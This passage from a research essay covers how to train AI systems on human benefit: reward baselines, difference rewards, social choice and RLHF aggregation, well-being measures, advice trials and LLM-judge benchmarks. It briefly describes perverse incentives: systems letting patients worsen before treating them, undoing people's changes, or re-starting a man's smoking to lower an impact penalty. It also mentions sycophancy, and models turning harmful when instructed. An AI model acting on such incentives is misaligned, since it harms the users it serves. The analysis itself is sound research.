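| The system treats promptly | 80 − 20 = +60 | 80 − 80 = 0 | 80 − 80 = 0 |
| The system treats late | 70 − 20 = +50 | 70 − 80 = −10 | 70 − 40 = +30 |

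The usual standard handles omission best, because it reflects the doctor's duty to treat. It fails on Alice's theft of the clubs, because Eve would have taken them if Alice had behaved normally. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive answer by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed and counting only the direct effect of the theft. But if Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death, they count the torture she prevented. Their definition lets the user decide which effects to include.

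In the late-treatment case, prompt treatment scores 10 points higher than late treatment under either of the first two baselines. The system's actions don't affect either baseline, so subtracting it changes both scores by the same amount. But the system can lower the patient's state just before treatment by waiting, so a system trained on that baseline would learn to let people get worse before helping them.

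A different drawback of the usual standard is that a system gets no credit for meeting it. Beckers and colleagues suggest a range of defaults, with harm below it, benefit above it and neither within it. In their example, guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a present worth between $15 and $20. A training signal that rewarded only benefit in this sense would give no reward for ordinary competent help.

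Researchers have found related problems with impact penalties, which discourage a system from changing the world more than its task requires. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) describes two. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the system has an incentive to undo changes that people make. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the system never acted, the system has an incentive to reverse its own effects. For example, a system that had helped a man stop smoking could reduce its penalty by getting him to start again.

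A common fix is the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it so that the system is not penalized repeatedly for one action or at all for staying idle. If the same baseline were used to calculate reward, however, it would encourage late treatment. Treating the infected patient promptly earns 80 − 40 = 40 in the first week and nothing in the second. Waiting a week to treat the patient earns nothing in the first week and 70 − 20 = 50 in the second.

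*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that the stepwise baseline also removes an agent's incentive to undo its own effects, even when it should. For example, a robot that opens a window to clean it should close it before it rains. Doing nothing can also be dangerous as a baseline, as it is for a moving car. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests a baseline such as following the road, but notes that a safe default is hard to define for tasks in general.

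### Difference rewards

When several systems act together, a developer also has to work out how much each contributed. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied this problem in groups of learning agents. One solution, which they call the Wonderful Life reward in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, pays each agent

team's result − team's result with this agent's part removed.

The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's result. Rewarding every agent with the whole team's result has the same property, but then each agent's reward also varies with what the others do, so the agent learns slowly which of its own actions helped.

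In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a problem in which agents choose a night to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor crowded. Both rewards led the agents to the best possible attendance. When only one night counted, agents rewarded for the team's result took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents rewarded for the difference. When all seven nights counted equally, agents rewarded for the team's result took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the others.

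Difference rewards use a no-action baseline, so they have the same problem with pre-emption. Suppose two assistants monitor the infected patient and both spot the infection in time. Removing either one would not change the outcome, so each gets a reward of 80 − 80 = 0, and neither would lose any reward if it stopped monitoring. If one stops, the other's reward rises to 80 − 20 = 60.

Another baseline is the agent's own average behaviour. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the resulting reward the Aristocrat utility. Agents can learn from this reward more easily, but it is harder to compute because the developer must evaluate the team's result across the actions the agent might have taken.

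Even the simpler version requires a way to calculate the team's result with one agent missing. For the bar, the developer can subtract one visitor and apply the formula again, but no such formula exists for a person's life. To reward an assistant for the difference it made to someone, a developer would need to predict whether that person would otherwise have asked a friend, searched the web or given up. Removing the assistant's part while leaving everything else unchanged could exaggerate the benefit, because it would ignore the help a friend might have given. A randomised trial can estimate the assistant's average effect on a group, but it would not show which of the assistant's many replies produced that effect, especially if it took months to appear.

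## Whose benefit counts and who decides

Even a perfect estimate of an assistant's average effect on a group would not show who gained and who lost. A developer trains one model on one score, but people with conflicting interests use the model, so the score has to combine their interests.

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, and its developer is considering a new way of answering a common question. Sixty users would each gain 1 unit of benefit from the change, and the other forty would each lose 3. If all the users vote for their own benefit, the change wins by 60 to 40. But it would reduce total benefit by 60 units (60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60), so a developer who wants to maximise total benefit would keep the old policy.

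### Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. His theorem is about choices between gambles, which are options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough to describe as maximising the expected value of some utility number.
2. Society's preferences are consistent in the same way.
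3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the third premise is strengthened so that society also follows any preference that nobody opposes, every weight is positive.

Critics often reject the second premise. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug and would benefit from it equally. Giving it to either patient has the same expected total benefit as tossing a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. His view conflicts with expected utility theory, under which a gamble cannot be better than its best outcome. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that fair treatment is itself a benefit and so belongs in the patients' utilities.

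The theorem also does not determine the weights. If we multiply all of a person's utility numbers by ten, they describe the same choices, but that person counts ten times as much in the sum unless we reduce their weight to match. Equal weights therefore mean little until someone has put everyone's gains on a common scale, and people's choices between gambles do not supply one. In the example, the case against X depends on that scale. If the developer has overestimated the forty people's losses by a factor of two, each person's actual loss is 1.5, and X leaves the total unchanged.

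One possible solution is to rescale each person's scores so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. With two options, X then gets 60 points and the old policy gets 40, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining human feedback, assumes only that everyone's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1. This limits each person's influence on the total without requiring everyone to use the whole range, but someone must still decide what a reward of 1 means for different people.

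### Arrow's theorem and the limits of rankings

A developer who distrusts such comparisons could use only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows what this costs. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

1. The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
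2. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. It ranks A above B if everyone does.
4. It ranks A against B using only people's preferences between those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that one person's preferences settle the collective ranking whatever everyone else wants.

The usual response is to relax the fourth condition, but many rules then remain, and they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

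- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs starts from the majority votes, which form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It drops the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, and B wins.

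Harsanyi's sum escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses the strength of people's preferences, which rankings leave out.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

RLHF already combines people's preferences by such a rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons from varied raters ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response to another candidate, averaged over the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal chances of each pair being compared, and a model that can give each response any score. When such a model fits the data as well as it can, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win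 rate, so the response that wins most often on average gets the highest score.

In the example, the reward model scores X above the old policy by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If each of the forty lost 300 units instead of 3, the gap would still be 0.41, because each would still have one vote.

The scores also depend on which answers are compared. Suppose the developer adds a clumsy paraphrase of the old answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. X beats each of the other two in 60% of comparisons, so its average is 0.6. The old answer wins 40% of comparisons with X and all of those with the paraphrase, so its average is 0.7. It now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about it or X. Here the paraphrase favours the option with the larger total, but a clumsy paraphrase of X would have helped X. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and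 colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though the developer must first choose how to measure closeness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic version of the vote, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

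The reward model does rank responses by average benefit if raters' disagreements are random, independent, and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the grant matters far more to one group. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when raters always choose the response they prefer, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

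Developers learn a little more about how much raters care when raters are less consistent. Suppose people vote according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so that they make more mistakes when less is at stake for them. Those who gain 1 unit from X then vote for it 73% of the time, those who lose 3 vote for it 5% of the time, and X loses with about 46% of the vote. If everyone becomes more consistent, with β = 2, X wins with about 53%. Halpern and colleagues report a general version of this result, in which the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and what RLHF achieves grows at least in proportion to raters' consistency. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to be preferred at least half the time in direct comparisons with any rival. It has the best possible worst-case guarantee when each rater makes one comparison, but it would still choose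 X if raters were perfectly consistent.

Ignoring strength of preference has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and people can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she is honest, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she thinks it deserves. The median is 6 either way, so using it would remove her incentive to lie, but it would also ignore how bad she thinks the response is. The Borda count can also reward misreporting.

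Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the model this information. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving one. A version that judged each response by the bottom of its range did so for 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method could flag the Pell Grant as a topic on which users disagree, but someone would still have to find out how much each group stood to lose.

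### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly, using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. In one of their designs, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate a response, and the developer combines the predictions for a representative sample of everyone the system affects. The admissions company could then weight low-income students by their share of applicants instead of their smaller share of its customers.

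Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The developer could then optimise any measure of welfare, but would still have to choose one. Suppose one response gives everybody 2 units of utility, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is higher for the first response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

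A good rule for combining preferences may also lose its good properties in training. Reward models must generalise from limited data, so they cannot score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind of reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. This violates Arrow's third condition, which ordinary voting rules easily satisfy.

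### Is a system trained on reward a utilitarian?

*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that anyone who builds "beneficial AI" with reinforcement learning is already committed to utilitarianism. A reinforcement learner chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time. An act utilitarian judges each action by whether it maximises utility, and a hedonistic one treats pleasure and pain as the signals of utility. Roff concludes from this shared structure that the learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, and that people who call such a system beneficial are equating benefit with the greatest good for the greatest number.

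The argument shows a similarity in form, but utilitarianism also makes claims about what to maximise. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) lists what a program needs to apply the hedonistic version: the people affected and, for each possible action, the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure. A shop's sales figures contain none of this. The same learning algorithm could maximise votes, the position of the worst-off person or the number of promises kept, and a utilitarian would object to each of these as a final goal. Roff accepts much of this, since she calls reward design a normative choice and says someone must decide who counts. But her example of act utilitarian reasoning, a person who jumps a queue for her own benefit, is closer to egoism, because a utilitarian would also count the delay to everyone behind her.

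X benefits the most people, but keeping the old policy produces the greatest total benefit, so the slogan "the greatest good for the greatest number" does not settle the vote either.

A narrower version of Roff's claim is right. Standard training maximises average reward across conversations, so small gains to many users can outweigh a disaster for one. If the reward measures each user's benefit, this is utilitarian aggregation, which has the familiar problem that it could justify humiliating one person to please everyone else. Roff suggests looking at constraints on what an AI system may do. Reinforcement learning allows such constraints, as well as rewards that give extra weight to severe losses, but unless a developer adds something like these, training maximises the average.

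### People outside the conversation

Now suppose the forty people who lose from X never use the assistant. Only the other sixty people vote, so X wins unanimously. The total benefit to users is +60, although the total for everyone is still −60.

Anderson and colleagues point out that commercial training mostly optimises each user's satisfaction, so it largely misses effects on other people. If a user asks for help in a quarrel with her sister, the sister has no way to rate the reply. They cite research in which sycophantic models reduced users' intentions to act for the good of others, so the agreement that pleases the user may leave her sister worse off. Other effects, such as political polarisation, appear only across many conversations. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to others and on damage to shared knowledge, and would check whether some groups get more agreement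 or more pushback than others.

Conitzer and colleagues would start from everyone the system affects, then draw a representative sample or let people elect representatives. They note that small children and animals may need others to speak for them. Laukkonen and colleagues also include animals, and perhaps future AI systems, and they warn that models will tend to serve whoever has the most economic power or whose preferences are easiest to discern. Voting can't settle whose benefit counts, because someone has to decide who may vote before a vote can be held.

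### Paternalism

Training on benefit also raises the question of who decides what is good for the user. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. They want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that users and communities decide what the system should pursue. Under this approach, a user may also choose a system that simply follows instructions.

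They also want many centres of oversight. They argue that knowledge of what makes a good life is local and scattered, so any central definition would become paternalistic or authoritarian. Under their proposals, communities could write their own values to run on top of a general model, and members who disagreed could leave or adapt a copy. Companies and charities could sell competing versions. Governments could define broad goals and license private regulators to audit the systems. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values. They admit that their position is not neutral, since it favours liberty and pluralism, which some cultures reject.

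Separate systems work best when one group's choice has little effect on anyone else. Conitzer and colleagues compare the idea to diners who split up because they cannot agree on a restaurant, and they note that a national government may need a single system for everyone. Splitting up also leaves disagreements within each group. In one of Laukkonen and colleagues' examples, a parent buys a homeschooling package from an educational charity and chooses the values of the system that the child has to learn from.

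Anderson and colleagues respond to the worry about paternalism by giving each user control. In their opt-in mode, users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. When it pushed back, it would briefly give a reason based on the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user could then override it, change the goal or switch modes. This answers the simplest objection, that people would be coached without asking for it.

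A harder problem is what an assistant should do when a user overrides a goal he set earlier. Suppose a smoker asks an assistant on Monday to coach him to quit, then tells it on Friday night to order cigarettes. If the assistant always accepts the override, the coaching fails whenever his resolve weakens. If it can refuse, it may hold him to a wish he now rejects. Anderson and colleagues give priority to the override, while Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist what a user says he wants. Neither opting in nor overriding gives a say to other people affected by the smoker's choice, such as his baby.

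An opt-in mode also needs a default for everyone who doesn't opt in. If nine users in ten never open the settings, the developer has chosen for those nine. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people, and say that someone should audit these choices. An audit could measure how many people a default steers, but to judge whether it steers them well, the auditors would have to decide for themselves what benefits users, a judgement that user choice was supposed to leave to the users.

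## Measuring benefit to people

Most measures of well-being rely largely on people's own judgement of how their lives are going. Others record health, spending or behaviour. Researchers assess a measure partly by its reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same result when nothing has changed. They often express reliability as a correlation between two sets of answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

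### Questions about life as a whole

Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. Respondents rate five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. In the original study, totals taken two months apart correlated at 0.82. Over four years the correlation falls to about 0.54, which is reasonable if people's lives change. The scale is steady enough to follow someone for months, but its statements are very broad. For example, good advice about a television will hardly affect how someone rates the statement about having got the important things they want in life.

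The Cantril ladder is a single question that asks people to imagine a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to choose the step they are on. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers. One question is quick to ask, but it gives noisier results than five questions. When the economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked women a single question about life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, the answers correlated at only about 0.6. Nilsson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the image of a ladder makes people think more about wealth and power than other wordings do.

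Governments can add up survey answers about life satisfaction by converting them into WELLBYs, or well-being-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If an assistant raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 users by 0.1 for three months, it would produce 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 25 WELLBYs. In its 2021 guidance, the UK Treasury valued each at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the total would be worth about £325,000. This calculation assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everyone.

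Mood and the preceding questions can affect all three measures. People also use the numbers differently, and comparing one person's answers over time only partly solves this, because her standards can change. Someone whose coach teaches her to expect more from her friendships may still rate her life 6 out of 10 after it has improved.

The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, divides well-being into parts. It has 23 questions, answered from 0 to 10. Fifteen cover positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and the rest cover negative emotion, health, loneliness and overall happiness. The engagement questions are the least consistent with one another. A developer could use the separate scores to see whether an assistant helps people get things done but leaves them lonelier. In practice the parts are correlated, and Goodman and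 colleagues found in 2018 that PERMA scores and ordinary measures of subjective well-being correlated at 0.98 after a correction for measurement error. The list of parts resembles an objective list theory, but the data are self-reports, so someone whose friends are deceiving her could score highly on relationships.

### Health, money and behaviour

Health economists measure benefit with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies time by a weight for health. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so raising someone's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces one QALY. Patients often report their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The weights usually come from members of the public who imagine being in each state of health. People who live with a disability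 often rate their lives higher than the public expects, so the result depends on whom researchers ask. The QALY also misses most of what a general assistant does, because it doesn't count benefits such as finding a more interesting job unless the person's health changes.

Willingness to pay puts every kind of benefit in the same unit, but rich people can offer more than poor people for the same improvement, and people tend to name higher prices in surveys than they actually pay. It can also conflict with reported well-being. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that the median Facebook user wanted about $100 to give up the site for four weeks, yet the users they paid to leave reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. A signal based on willingness to pay would have counted Facebook as a large benefit, though Facebook may have given people things that well-being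 questions overlook, such as news of their friends.

Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they reach a goal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed what they did with the money. *Bloom* (2025) compared versions of an exercise programme with and without a language model as coach. Weekly activity, measured as time weighted by effort, rose by 334 units with the model and 346 without it. Participants reported their own activity, and the changes varied far more between individuals than between the group averages, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

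Regret is a natural measure for advice, but it can take a long time to appear. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a model that adapted to a survey about them or to their earlier conversations, and others used one with no personal information. The groups did not differ significantly in regret about what they had shared or decided, but five days may be too short to regret a decision about a relationship.

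The same trial shows why it helps to record behaviour as well as ask people about it. Participants in all three groups reported similar levels of self-disclosure. But when Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal details in the transcripts, they found that disclosure had grown slightly faster among people whose model remembered earlier sessions.

### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice from a chatbot makes people better off. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, and each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

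The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific steps, and whether the model received personal information about the user. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Participants answered questionnaires before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned. The researchers combined ten instruments, on topics including mood, sleep, anxiety, depression and social life, into one well-being score.

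At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice at similar rates whether the stakes were low or high. The table gives the differences in how much well-being changed from the start, with 95% intervals in brackets.

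| Comparison | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice minus hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice using personal information minus hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| People who followed advice minus people who did not, personal advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| People who followed advice minus people who did not, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

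Talking about a problem left people slightly worse off than talking about a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Advice that used personal information did better than advice that did not, by 0.05 at the follow-up, but it did no better than talking about a hobby.

The last two rows matter most for anyone who wants a training signal. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, and the gap was the same whether they had asked for personal advice or talked about hobbies. A developer who looked only at the first group might conclude that the personal advice worked. But acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or those who act on suggestions may already have been more likely to improve. When asked directly, those who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not,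 and this gap was also the same in both kinds of chat.

By the follow-up, roughly 6–8% of participants in every group had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or had become clearly worse. Without the hobby group as a control, a critic could have mistakenly blamed the advice for these cases.

The trial found that personal advice had no measurable benefit over a friendly chat. It cannot show how either compares with no chat, because every participant talked to an AI system. Luettgau and colleagues tested one short conversation with one model in a mostly healthy population, and they used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the model's messages. People who have serious problems or consult a system every day might respond differently.

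### Trials that found gains

Several later trials found improvements. In the largest and longest, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy with an AI chatbot. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and subjective well-being, which is within the range for psychotherapy. Women with access also slept better, missed less work, and were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the past month.

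Use of the app was a poor guide to its benefit. In the first week 82% of the women with access used it, but after six months fewer than 10% did, so a developer who measured benefit by time spent would have concluded that the app was failing. Angelucci and colleagues also gave a random half of the treated women three extra months of access. These women used the app 39% more but gained no further benefit. The researchers think people learned helpful habits early and kept them up.

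In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 486 US students, giving some an app called Flourish for six weeks and putting the rest on a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also improved more on loneliness and belonging, but the app had no significant effect on negative emotion, depression or anxiety. On a broad measure of flourishing, their scores stayed level while those of the waiting group fell slightly. A before-and-after comparison of the app users alone would have missed this benefit, because the app helped them avoid a decline. Two of the six researchers work for the app's maker and a third holds shares in it.

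In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 254 adults either had one session with a chatbot designed to change unhelpful beliefs about a breakup or only answered surveys. Among the 173 who answered after a month, distress had fallen by 9.84 points with the chatbot and 7.26 points without it, so about three-quarters of the chatbot group's improvement would probably have happened anyway. The chatbot's advantage was 0.26 standard deviations after a month, smaller than after a week.

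These trials differ from the one by Luettgau and colleagues in ways that could explain the gains. The researchers tested systems designed for a particular purpose, mostly over weeks or months, and some recruited people who were already distressed. They also compared the systems with a waiting list, surveys or no access, so part of the effect may have come from participants feeling supported or expecting to improve.

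Trials with a more demanding comparison have given mixed results. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, young adults who used a conversational AI platform did better than those in group therapy on anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction, at the end and at a later follow-up. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment only, and found no significant group differences in depression or anxiety. But with about 62 people per group, they had a good chance of detecting only effects of about half a standard deviation or more.

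### What a signal costs

Researchers write the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d² people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because d is squared, the trial needs four times as many people if the effect is half as large.

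Suppose a developer wants to know which of two replies is better for people. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen person given the better reply would score higher than a randomly chosen person given the worse one, if scores follow a bell curve.

| True effect (d) | People per group | Chance that a single pair of people gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
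| 0.2 | 392 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 51.4% |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 50.3% |

An effect of 0.2 would be large for one conversation, and a single reply probably has a much smaller effect. Students in the Flourish trial used the app on about 21 days. If each day had contributed equally to the gain of 0.33, one day's use would have had an effect of about 0.016. A trial would need around 63,500 people per group to detect an effect that small.

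Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, or about $56 each for the intake survey, five sessions and a bonus. At that rate, comparing two replies with a true effect of 0.05 would cost about $700,000. A modest training set of 100,000 pairs of replies would need 1.25 billion participants if each took part once.

Better measurement can reduce the sample sizes needed. Luettgau and colleagues measured each person before and after, which removed much of the variation between people. The width of their intervals suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.4. If the scores themselves had a standard deviation of about 1, as is usual for combined scores of this kind, the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.05 falls from 6,272 per group to about 1,000. Angelucci and colleagues suggest collecting outcomes by text message, which is quicker and cheaper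 than a full survey.

Training does not require certainty about which reply in each pair is better. A reward model can combine weak evidence from many similar replies, so a developer could test a general policy, such as questioning a user's account of a quarrel instead of agreeing with it. If the policy changes well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 784 people would probably detect it. But the trial would measure only the average effect, while the model has to reply to individual users. If questioning helps some users and hurts others, the trial needs enough people of each kind to measure both effects.

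Well-being surveys provide late and scarce feedback, and Anderson and colleagues call the difficulty of learning from it a credit-assignment problem. The surveys are practical for comparing whole systems or broad policies, but they are far too expensive to use for scoring each reply directly.

### The privacy cost of following people up

To learn from later outcomes, a developer has to link what people told the system with what happened to them afterwards, which puts their privacy at risk. Researchers running trials can limit that risk. Luettgau and colleagues kept chat logs only in their own secure storage and told participants this before they consented. Akbulut and colleagues collected life events, hobbies and psychological test scores, and let participants have all their data deleted at the end.

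These protections are harder to maintain in training. A company can delete a survey answer from a database, but it cannot easily remove that answer's influence from a model already trained on it. The most informative outcomes are also among the most private, such as psychotherapy, sleep and missed work in the Mexican trial. Users may also tell a system slightly more if it remembers them in order to follow their progress, judging by the disclosure counts in *Tailored to you*.

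Asking permission protects users but makes the data less representative, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. People also stop answering. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey about a year later. The study found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. It used a statistical correction for people who had dropped out, but any such correction depends on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody observed. Luettgau and colleagues kept far more participants, but they waited only a few weeks and raised the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 an hour for the second session.

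### Benchmarks that use models as judges

Following people to measure benefit is slow and intrusive, so several groups score a model's replies instead. They give the model a set of test questions and have another language model judge the answers. This takes seconds per reply, but it doesn't measure how the reply affects anyone.

In 2025, the organisation Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, a benchmark of about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It scores replies on principles that include respect for the user's attention and long-term well-being. The team first scored some replies by hand to check the method, then used three language models as judges. About two-thirds of the models tested became actively harmful when told to disregard users' well-being. This is evidence of how easily instructions can change a model's behaviour, but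 not of how much the default replies help users.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including relationships, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Language models judge the open-ended answers. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a poor result in one area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The best model at launch scored 72 out of 100. The choice of areas affects the ranking, and a user with no interest in religion might reasonably object to the inclusion of faith and spirituality.

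Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench, also in 2025, to measure whether an assistant leaves people in charge of their own lives. One language model writes the users' messages and another scores the replies on six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Anthropic's models had the highest overall score but the lowest score for not manipulating users' values.

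A judge can be only as good as the human ratings used to check it. Luettgau and colleagues asked licensed clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to rate sample replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), to validate the judge that screened their chats for harmful advice. The experts often disagreed, with agreement ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 across subjects on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team removed the least consistent raters and the most disputed replies, then trained a small model on the remaining 6,274 examples. With the middle level excluded, the model separated clearly safe from clearly harmful replies with 96% accuracy, but it chose the right level on the full five-point scale only 70% of the time. A judge trained this way can catch obvious harm, but much of the everyday advice that a benefit signal would have to rank falls in the range where experts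 disagree.

Advice that experts rate highly may not bring people a lasting benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular human advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Yet in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, GPT-4o's advice improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies. The two studies used different questions and different people, so their results do not contradict each other.

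None of the three benchmarks came with evidence that people who use a high-scoring model go on to live better. Researchers could test this affordably by randomly assigning 392 people to each of ten models with different scores and checking whether the people with higher-scoring models did better. Participants would cost about $220,000 at the rates Akbulut and colleagues paid. If the scores did predict outcomes, a developer could use the judge as a cheaper substitute for surveys, at least until training on its scores taught models to raise them without helping people.

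## What happens when a measure of benefit is optimised

Developers can test a measure of benefit only on behaviour they have already seen. Training then searches for behaviour that scores higher. Whether the new behaviour benefits people depends on how the measure's errors relate to it and on how far the training goes.

### A score that leaves something out

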